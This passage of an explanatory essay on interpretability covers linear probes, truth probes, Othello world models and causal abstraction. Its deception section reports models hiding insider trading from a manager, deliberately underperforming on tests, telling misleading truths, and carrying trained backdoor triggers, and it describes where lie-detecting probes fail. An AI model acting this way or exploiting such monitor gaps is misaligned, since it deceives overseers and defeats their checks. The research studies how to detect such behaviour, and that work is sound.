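The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, and takes a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is fair if "encodes" means only that the information is present and easy to decode. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe's accuracy comes from memorisation, but it is not evidence that the network itself uses this information.

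### Information the brain may not read

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brain scans. A common type of scan measures changes in blood oxygen in blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, each containing a very large number of neurons. Researchers train a decoder to predict what a person is looking at from the pattern across many blocks. When the decoder succeeds, they often conclude that the region represents what the person is looking at.

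In 2019 the philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein called the inference from decoding to representation the "decoder's dictum" and argued against it. Successful decoding shows that the information is available to the experimenter, who has the whole pattern of activity and labels to train on. The rest of the brain has neither, and the signals it receives along particular connections may not carry what the decoder found. Ritchie and colleagues recommend linking the decoded pattern to behaviour, for example by checking whether it predicts how well people do on a task.

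In a 2007 experiment, Mark Williams, Sabrina Dang and Nancy Kanwisher had people categorise objects that appeared very briefly. They could decode the category from activity in both early visual areas and the lateral occipital cortex, a later region that responds to objects. The category information was stronger for correct answers than for wrong ones only in the lateral occipital cortex, so there was no sign that people's answers depended on the information in the early areas. This result is still a correlation, since something else, such as attention, could have improved both the activity pattern and the answer.

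### Places and dates

One of the best-known successes of linear probes is a map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Llama 2, then a leading family of open models. They recorded the activation at the end of each name and used *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights W that minimise

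‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the activation for one name, and Y contains the true coordinates or dates. The λ term penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting patterns that occur only in the training names.

The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. The error columns show the share of other names that the probe put closer to the true place or date than it put the right name, so guessing would give 0.5. "Left out" means the probe had no training examples from the same country, state, borough, century, decade or year as the name being tested.

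| What the probe predicted | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error | Error when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release dates of songs, books and films | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
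| Dates of news headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probes did hardly any better, so a weighted sum could extract most of the readable information. Gurnee and Tegmark kept each artist's works together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a probe trained on one Queen song could have dated another by identifying the band.

They left whole countries out of the probe's training data to answer an objection they had raised themselves. Suppose the model has a separate variable for each country, such as "is in France", but doesn't represent where France is. The probe could learn from its labels to add 46 degrees of latitude whenever that variable is on. It would place every French town near the middle of France and still score well, but the geographical information would be in the probe, not the model. Such a probe should do badly on a country for which it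 had no labels.

The error for countries left out of the probe's training rose from 0.071 to 0.164, which is still much better than guessing. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude. They concede that variables for larger regions, such as "is in western Europe", could produce a similar result. The evidence is better for dates, where leaving out a century or a decade hardly changed the error.

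The researchers also found single neurons whose values follow place or date. Nobody had trained these neurons on a map, so they are harder to dismiss as an artifact of the probe. However, the researchers selected them from a great many neurons because their weights resembled the probe's.

A harder objection to answer is that these results might only reflect patterns in text. Towns that are close together tend to appear in the same articles, and Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that one can partly reconstruct the positions of cities from how their names occur in writing. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did something similar for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. Because Middle-earth is fictional, their method must have recovered a pattern in the book. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

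Better accuracy doesn't answer the objection, because a bigger model could encode more about which names appear together. To tell whether the variable tracks location or appearance in similar texts, we need cases where the two differ. English texts probably mention Sydney with London far more often than Tunis with London, although Tunis is much closer. If the probe's errors placed Sydney too close to London, "appears in similar texts" would be a better label than "location".

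Later work has mostly refined the account of how models encode these variables. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 works and 17,381 American places with the smallest Llama 2 model. Its method looks for several smooth functions of the date that weighted sums of the activations can predict, rather than only a single direction along which the year increases. Together, these functions trace out a curve. A linear probe for the year would then be reading one projection of that curve. The labels are still real dates and places, so this does not settle whether the model's variable is about the world or about text.

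### Looking for truth without labels

A probe for truth would be most useful for sentences whose truth we can't look up, or when a model outputs one answer and its activations are evidence for another. But training a probe on labels requires sentences whose truth people already know, such as sentences about where Marseille is.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and expected few other features in a model to have this property. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), works as follows:

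1. Turn each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No".
2. Record the activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, by minimising the average over all questions of

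L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

4. Answer each question by the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. Answering 0.5 every time would also make it zero, so the right-hand term penalizes unconfident answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two answers of 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero. The loss does not determine which of the two resulting groups contains the true statements. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labeling was more accurate, so the score could not fall below 50%.

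Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. A further test checked whether CCS stayed accurate when a model's answers got worse, as one would want if it had found a truth variable. Putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

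### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly, contrary to the expectation that few other features would. For example, suppose h is 1 if the question contains the letter q and 0 if it doesn't. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, then p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) is zero and the smaller of the two probabilities is zero, so the loss is zero.

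The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds. They asked a model with 70 billion weights whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS's accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, perfectly separated the texts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

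In a more realistic version, the text included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt described Alice as always answering questions about companies incorrectly because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers about companies but were relatively accurate on other topics.

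Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label for what these probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when Alice's view appears in the text, a probe could get the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one she used.

A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so these failures don't show that the information about the reviews was missing. CCS found whatever stood out most in the activations. A simpler method, which ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations differ most, made similar predictions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to reduce this problem by normalising clusters of activations. Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to avoid distractions like bananas but still pick up the opinions of people like Alice. A model that predicts text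 needs to represent what many people believe, and each person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth.

### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on plain factual sentences and their negations, using a Llama model with about 30 billion weights. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04, whether or not they were true. The probe was detecting the word "not", which the subtraction in step 2 should have hidden.

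Probes trained with labels had trouble with negation too. Levinstein and Herrmann used a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had published earlier in 2023 to train probes on true and false sentences about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer, on scientific facts that were not in their training data, but 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

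That is worse than guessing. A probe for "true and without a negation" would classify every negated sentence as false and score about 50%. A probe unaffected by "not" would score about 18%, because it would be wrong on each negated sentence whose original it had classified correctly. These probes scored between the two. Reversing their answers would make them right about 60% of the time, but we could do that only if we already knew which sentences contained a negation. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

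Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success later in 2023. Using very simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, they found that probes trained on one subject often worked on others, especially in larger models and when the training data included negated statements. They favoured setting a probe's weights to the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. They also trained probes to detect whether a text was likely, and these distinguished true statements from false ones poorly, particularly where the true statement was not the likelier text. So "true" describes what their truth probes detected better than "likely to be written" does, at least for such statements.

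In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained why negation had caused trouble. They found one direction in the activations that tracks whether a sentence is true, and another that also tracks truth but with its sign reversed for negated sentences.

In the two-number example, let the first number be about 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones. Let the second be about 2 if the claim without its "not" is true, and −2 if it is false. For sentences without a negation, both numbers have the same sign, so the probe with weights (1, 2) uses both. "Tripoli is not in Norway" is true, but the claim inside it is false, so its activation is (1, −2). The probe gives it 1 − 4 = −3, or a probability of 0.05 that the sentence is true. If we train on both kinds of sentence, the second number averages to zero, so the average activations are (1, 0) for true sentences and (−1, 0) for false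 ones. The new weights (1, 0) classify all four kinds correctly. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this principle that was right about 94% of the time on simple statements.

This is the same problem as with cats and fur, and it has the same remedy, but we can't write the necessary examples for every rival. For example, to rule out "true or asserted in textbooks", one of the rivals Levinstein and Herrmann list, we would need sentences that textbooks assert but that we know are false.

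Not every sentence has to be true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises the assumptions behind earlier truth probes and proposes a probe with more than two classes. It combines this probe with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for expressing how uncertain each classification is.

### From truth to deception

Even a probe that could perfectly tell whether a statement is true would make mistakes as a lie detector. It would flag every false sentence in a novel, and it would pass a statement that is true but misleading. Suppose the greenhouse owner asks the guard whether anyone broke in, and the guard replies that the door alarm never rang, knowing that the burglar used the window. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive in this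 way. If a probe reads only whether the model's statement is true, making it more accurate will make it more likely to miss these cases.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore trained probes to detect deception itself in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One training set paired conversations in which the model was told to be honest with ones in which it was told to be dishonest. Another came from simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model, acting as a trader, uses an illegal tip and hides this from its manager, or when it deliberately does badly on a test.

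They measured success by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and their probe scored between 0.96 and 0.999. When they set the threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of ordinary conversations, unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

Whether these rates are good enough depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The false-alarm rate could also be higher in settings where deception is a concern, because an honest trader's response about insider trading resembles a dishonest trader's more than a reply to a recipe request does. Goldowsky-Dill and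 colleagues concluded that the performance was promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

Broader tests have been less encouraging. Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues assembled more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. They found that existing detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those a reader could not identify from the conversation alone, where a probe would be most useful.

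In the same year, Anthropic compared several ways of detecting lies, including lies it had trained models to tell. Asking the model whether its own statement was truthful gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, at 0.88, was to ask a model with extra training in honesty. Anthropic also tried truth probes, but they detected these lies no better than that method did.

### Who writes the labels?

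All these scores compare the probe with somebody's judgement of which responses were deceptive. That judgement requires knowing that the model believed something else and was trying to create a false belief. But the probe was meant to detect what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that we have no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what we know or think it knows.

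Researchers can get labels for lies and honest statements in three ways, and each relies on an assumption. If they instruct a model to lie, they know what it was asked to do, but the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. If they label sentences by the facts, the model's honest mistakes count as lies. If they compare the model's answer with what it says under neutral conditions, as in the MASK benchmark, they must assume the neutral answer is sincere.

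An agent's goal is as hard to label as its belief. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then showed that simple linear probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. The model may have been pursuing a hidden aim, or it may have had something closer to a conditioned reflex. If it was a reflex, the probe's variable is better described as "the trigger is present", and we have little reason to expect the same probe to work on a model that deceives to pursue its own aim.

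## Altering an internal variable and observing the effect

Suppose the greenhouse alarm has a small lamp on its casing that lights up whenever the door circuit breaks. The lamp predicts the bell perfectly, but if someone unscrews it, the bell still rings when the circuit breaks. The lamp carries information about the door that the alarm doesn't use. Probing can't distinguish the lamp from the circuit, because both vary with the door.

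If setting an internal variable X to a new value makes the agent act as it would if x, something in the world, had changed, the agent uses X as a stand-in for x. Any other kind of change in behavior, such as the change a stroke might make to a frog's hunting, doesn't show this.

### A board inside a network

The best-known test of this kind uses the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on colours all over the board, and a disc may change colour many times.

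Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network of the kind used for language on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E6, and the researchers gave the network neither the rules nor any description of a board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorisation can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

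They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. These probes got more than 25% wrong on the untrained network, so their extra power doesn't explain their success on the trained one.

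To find out whether the network used this board, the researchers edited it:

1. Give the network an unfinished game and pick one square, say one with a white disc.
2. Change the activation in small steps until the probe reports a black disc there. Each step is h′ = h − α ∂ℓ/∂h, where ℓ measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board and α sets the step size. The probe's weights stay fixed.
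3. Let the next layer compute, then repeat the edit there and in every later layer. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and only the repeated edits made the new colour stick.
4. Take the network's N likeliest moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. Count the illegal moves in this list and the legal ones missing from it.

In 1,000 tests with boards that can occur in a real game, the lists averaged 0.12 errors each, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in a list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. At least 94% of the lists must therefore have been entirely correct.

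Another 1,000 tests used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the average fell to 0.06 errors. This result is more impressive because a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which lists would have no basis for choosing the legal moves on such a board.

Li and colleagues also edited the squares one at a time and measured how much each edit reduced the probability of the network's top move. In almost all cases, the edits that reduced it most were to the squares that made the move legal.

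### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found evidence that the same network stored the board in a simpler form than the poor results of the linear probes had suggested. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right at most 75.0% of the time, but linear probes for "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%.

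Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". On Black's turn, 1 means a black disc, and on White's turn it means a white one. A linear probe for "black" would have to reverse the sign on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. Truth probes had the same problem with the word "not". The first linear probes failed because the researchers had trained them to detect "black" and "white" rather than "mine" and "yours".

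With the right labels, the researchers can edit a square by adding one vector, pointing towards "mine", "yours" or "empty", to the activation at each layer, instead of taking many small steps. The table gives the average number of errors per test.

| Edit | Study | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, possible boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
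| Change a disc's colour, impossible boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner, second half of the game | Nanda and colleagues | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Cancel the signal that a disc has just changed colour | Nanda and colleagues | 1.686 | 0.486 |

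### Is it one board?

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. The network therefore probably has a way of computing late moves without first computing the board. A simpler rule may be good enough late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The edits still worked in these positions, so the board variable also influences late moves.

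The network may not have a single method for working out the board either. Researchers who traced its computations in 2024 found a neuron that roughly follows this rule: if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Their best guess was that the network combines many such local rules, though they couldn't exclude a compact general method alongside them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) similarly describes neurons with decision trees, which are branching lists of yes/no conditions.

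A collection of local rules can still produce a variable that tracks the board, but that variable would be more likely to fail in rare positions, which matters if E includes them. Vafa and colleagues also ran their taxi-route test on Othello networks, replacing two routes to the same intersection with two openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1.

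A second network from the original study, trained on championship games, scored 0.00, even though the nonlinear probes had read more than 90% of squares correctly from its activations. The doubts about a coherent board are therefore much stronger for this network than for the one that Nanda and colleagues edited. It had seen only about 110,000 games, all by people trying to win, so either the amount or the kind of data could explain the difference in scores.

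Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. The models had also learned similar features of the board. Yuan and Søgaard call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work. The results make it less likely that the original finding was peculiar to one network, but the evidence that a network uses its representation of the board still comes from the edits.

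### Swapping values between runs

Editing an activation until a probe gives the desired output, or injecting a concept, may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. An *interchange intervention* instead takes the new value from a real run. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation of one part of the network. She then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces that part's activation with the recorded one, and lets the computation continue. Many researchers call this *activation patching*.

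The experimenter needs to predict what the swap should do, and can use an algorithm to do so. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. People and chimpanzees can do the task, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

In a version with coins, two pairs of coins lie on a table. The answer is "match" if the coins are alike in both pairs or different in both pairs, and "no match" otherwise. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

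- B₁ is 1 if the first two coins are alike and 0 if they differ.
- B₂ is the same for the second two.
- The answer is "match" if B₁ = B₂.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network for the task by hand. Let a₁ to a₄ be the four coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The first layer has four units:

h₁ = max(0, a₁ − a₂), h₂ = max(0, a₂ − a₁), h₃ = max(0, a₃ − a₄), h₄ = max(0, a₄ − a₃)

Let s = h₁ + h₂ and t = h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 if the coins in its pair are alike and 1 if they differ. The remaining layers compute

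Y = max(0, |s − t| − 0.99(s + t))

and the answer is "match" if Y is 0.

| First pair | Second pair | s | t | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | Alike | 0 | 0 | 0 | Match |
| Alike | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No match |
| Different | Alike | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No match |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Match |

The network gives the right answers, but it has no single unit for B₁. The hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together represent B₁, with B₁ = 1 when they are equal. A test can use heads–tails, heads–tails as the base. The values differ within both pairs, so the answer is "match". The source begins with tails–tails, which makes h₁ and h₂ both 0. Swapping these values into the base makes s 0 and leaves t at 1, so Y is 0.01 and the answer changes to "no match". Changing B₁ from 0 to 1 in the algorithm while leaving B₂ at 0 gives the same result.

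A swap can also refute a hypothesis, such as the claim that h₁ alone is B₁. Suppose the base is the same as before and the source begins with tails–heads. The first two coins differ in both inputs, so if h₁ alone were B₁, copying it from the source would change nothing. But h₁ is 0 in the source and h₂ is 0 in the base, so after the copy both are 0 and the answer changes to "no match". The unit h₁ carries some information about whether the coins are alike, but it is only part of the variable.

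If every such prediction holds, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Formally, let i be an intervention on the network L, and let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the algorithm A. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm. Then for every allowed i,

τ(run(L, i)) = run(A, ω(i))

Altering the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the alteration and then running the algorithm with it.

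Networks that learn from examples are rarely as tidy as this one. In 2024 Geiger and other colleagues examined networks that had learned a version of the task, and found no groups of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found counterparts to these variables after rotating the activations, which means replacing the individual numbers with weighted sums of them. The Othello network's "mine" is also a weighted sum rather than a single unit.

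### When the variable is wrong

The coin algorithm shows how a variable's causal role can satisfy Harding's three conditions for representation. In ordinary runs, B₂ carries information about whether the second two coins are alike, and the algorithm's answer depends on B₂. B₂ can also misrepresent the coins. If both show heads but someone sets B₂ to 0, the algorithm answers as though they differed. Geiger and colleagues argue that the part of a network that plays B₂'s role can have the same content, assuming we already know what the inputs and outputs stand for.

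Errors that arise without an experimenter's intervention are harder to classify. Suppose a trained network usually follows the algorithm, but one pair of different coins puts it into the state it normally enters when the coins are alike, so it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it misrepresents that pair.

However, another algorithm describes this network perfectly. It replaces B₂ with a variable for "alike, or this one odd pair", and under that algorithm the network made no mistake. The brain area that responds to "face or outlet" raised the same problem. Geiger and colleagues offer two reasons to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse. It is simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict behaviour better in general. The larger system may also treat the network's answer for the odd pair as a mistake and correct it. Neither reason comes from swapping activations, so an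 intervention can show what role a variable plays without showing which of its values are errors.

### An edit that works by the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that editing a variable can have the expected effect even if the network doesn't normally use that variable. The edit can activate what they call a "dormant parallel pathway", a route to the output that is inactive in ordinary runs.

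Suppose part of a network's activation for a picture is a pair of numbers, (a, b). The first number is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for every picture, although raising it would shift the output towards "cat". The network recognises cats by some other means.

The sum a + b is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so a probe that reads it is always right. An experimenter takes a dog picture, with activation (−1, 0), and adds 1 to both numbers to give it a cat's sum. The activation becomes (0, 1), and the output shifts towards "cat". The sum seems to pass both tests, since it predicts the species and changing it changes the answer. But of the two numbers, only a differs between cats and dogs and only b affects the output, so neither normally carries information about the animal to the output.

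The mistake is easy to expose in this example because the state (0, 1) never occurs in ordinary runs. If the experimenter copies both numbers from a real cat picture, she gets (1, 0), and the output doesn't change. An interchange intervention on a whole part of the network uses only values that the part takes in ordinary runs, but an intervention on a chosen direction within that part can still create a combination that never occurs.

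Makelov and colleagues don't reject edits to particular directions, and they explore what further evidence would justify trusting one. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include Geiger and Icard, replied in 2024 that by this definition even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. The reply casts doubt on how common the problem is and on what should count as an illusion. Edits still need to be checked, because the cat example holds whether or not we call it an illusion.

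The Othello edits may also have put the network into states that it never reaches by itself. But to explain the results, an inactive route would have to turn changes to many different squares into almost exactly the right list of legal moves, even on impossible boards. Such a route is much less likely than one that changes a single answer from "dog" to "cat".

### How much may the translation do?

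The definition of causal abstraction does not restrict which translations τ we may use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues summarise these assumptions as requiring that the network gives the right answers, that it is large enough for the algorithm to fit, and that each layer roughly preserves the distinctions made by the previous one. The result resembles the waterfall argument but is more troubling, because it holds even though the translation must also get the effects of interventions right.

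Geiger and colleagues describe another machine that shows how this can happen. It also solves the coin task, but with different internal variables. D₁ is 1 if the first two coins are alike. D₂ is the final answer, which the machine computes directly from all four coins and copies to the output. Nothing in the machine uses D₁, so, like the lamp on the alarm, it has no effect on the output.

We can nevertheless translate this machine into the original algorithm by defining B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. These definitions give the right values for every arrangement of the coins. To set B₁ to 0, however, the experimenter must both set D₁ to 0 and rewire D₂ so that it gives "match" exactly when the second two coins differ. The machine then behaves as the algorithm predicts, but only because she has built in the dependence she was supposed to be testing for.

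One remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as the weighted sums that worked for "mine" and "yours". Sutter and colleagues object that this assumes how networks store information, and that we will miss real variables if the assumption is wrong. Yet they see no principled way to balance a translation's accuracy against its complexity without it. The assumption does fail for some small networks. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, so one line could hold the same symbol at several positions. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that researchers have shown to work in such a nonlinear way.

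Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that even the odd machine implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use the translation to control it. But they argue that not every such claim explains much. We usually want an explanation that lets us predict what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after it has learned something new. If a child really works out whether each pair is alike, she should also manage the task with arrows that point up or down. A translation that has little to do with how the system works gives us no basis for such predictions.

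This suggests testing a translation by fitting it on some inputs and trying it on others, as we tested "mirrit" in rooms we hadn't used to choose its meaning. Some evidence suggests that simple translations pass. Jing Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that variables they had located using only linear translations helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task, such as when a price appeared in Turkish lira. A translation that merely encodes the answers for the inputs it was fitted on should do worse on this test, though the test doesn't set an exact limit on how complex a translation may be.

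### Putting a mouse somewhere else

The same reasoning applies to brains, although experimenters have much less control over them. *Place cells* are neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, that fire mainly when an animal is in a particular place. Researchers have long been able to work out where a rat is from the activity of its place cells, but this didn't show whether the rat used that activity to decide what to do.

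Nick Robinson and colleagues tested this in mice in 2020. Each mouse kept its head still and ran along a virtual corridor, where it had learned to lick for a reward in one zone. The researchers used a microscope to see which place cells fired in which part of the corridor. They had also made the neurons sensitive to light, so they could activate chosen cells with a laser.

When experimenters used a laser to activate a small group of place cells that normally fire in the reward zone, the mouse tended to lick as if it had reached the reward, even though it was elsewhere in the corridor. Activating cells for the start of the corridor did not produce the same licking, so the laser alone can't explain the behaviour. The activation biased the mouse's behaviour without fully controlling it, which is unsurprising because the mouse could still see the corridor and most of its place cells could still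 respond to its real position.

This is good evidence that the mice used the activity of these cells, but weaker evidence that the activity represents location. The mice also expected a drink in the reward zone, so cells that represented "a reward is available now" could have produced the same licking. To separate these explanations, one could teach a mouse to perform a different action at a place where it never gets a reward, then activate the cells for that place while the mouse is somewhere else. If the mouse performed that action, "location" would be the better label.

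## Translating a model's activations into words

A probe can find only a quantity that someone has thought of in advance, and an auditor who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer may not know which quantities to test for. Three newer tools translate activations into words, and two of them don't need the auditor to supply a question. None of the three relies on the model's own report, which could be deceptive, but the auditor still needs some other reason to believe the words are right.

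### Questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model under study. The user records some activations from that model and writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder in front of it for each activation. While the oracle processes the prompt, a program adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

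h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for length, so the added part is always as long as h. The oracle never receives the text that produced v.

The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In each kind, they knew the answer because they had the original text:

- *Instructions*: someone has told the model to talk like a pirate, for instance, and the oracle must describe its tone.
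- *Yes/no questions*: the oracle judges a text's sentiment or language, or whether a statement is true.
- *Missing words*: the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded activations.

These known answers are the only guarantee that an oracle's words are right. We can measure its accuracy on new questions of the same kinds, but nobody can label a million activations with the model's real reason for an answer. When an oracle is asked for that reason, it has to extrapolate from questions with known answers, such as those about pirates and film reviews.

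An activation oracle may also get the right answer without learning anything about the model's own processing. If it can recover the original text from the activation, it can answer as any reader of that text would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because one that only recovers text could score as well as one that picks up information about the model's processing.

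Karvonen and colleagues addressed this by training models on invented biographies of 100 people. They recorded activations while a model read only "My name is" and one of the names, so the text contained no clue to details such as the person's favourite food. For the three open models, the oracles answered questions about these details correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. Some of the information must have come from what the model had learned. But the models themselves answered open questions about the same details correctly more than 80% of the time, so asking a model that answers honestly was much more accurate than asking its oracle.

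The training doesn't teach an oracle to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it often guesses wrongly when it has little information. The question can also suggest an answer.

### Compressing an activation into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without the question. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h and writes an explanation z, which is a few short paragraphs of text. The *reconstructor* receives only z and tries to reproduce h. Training adjusts both to reduce the average squared error, or loss,

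L = E‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's attempt and E is an average over many activations and explanations. The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always answered h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always answering h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

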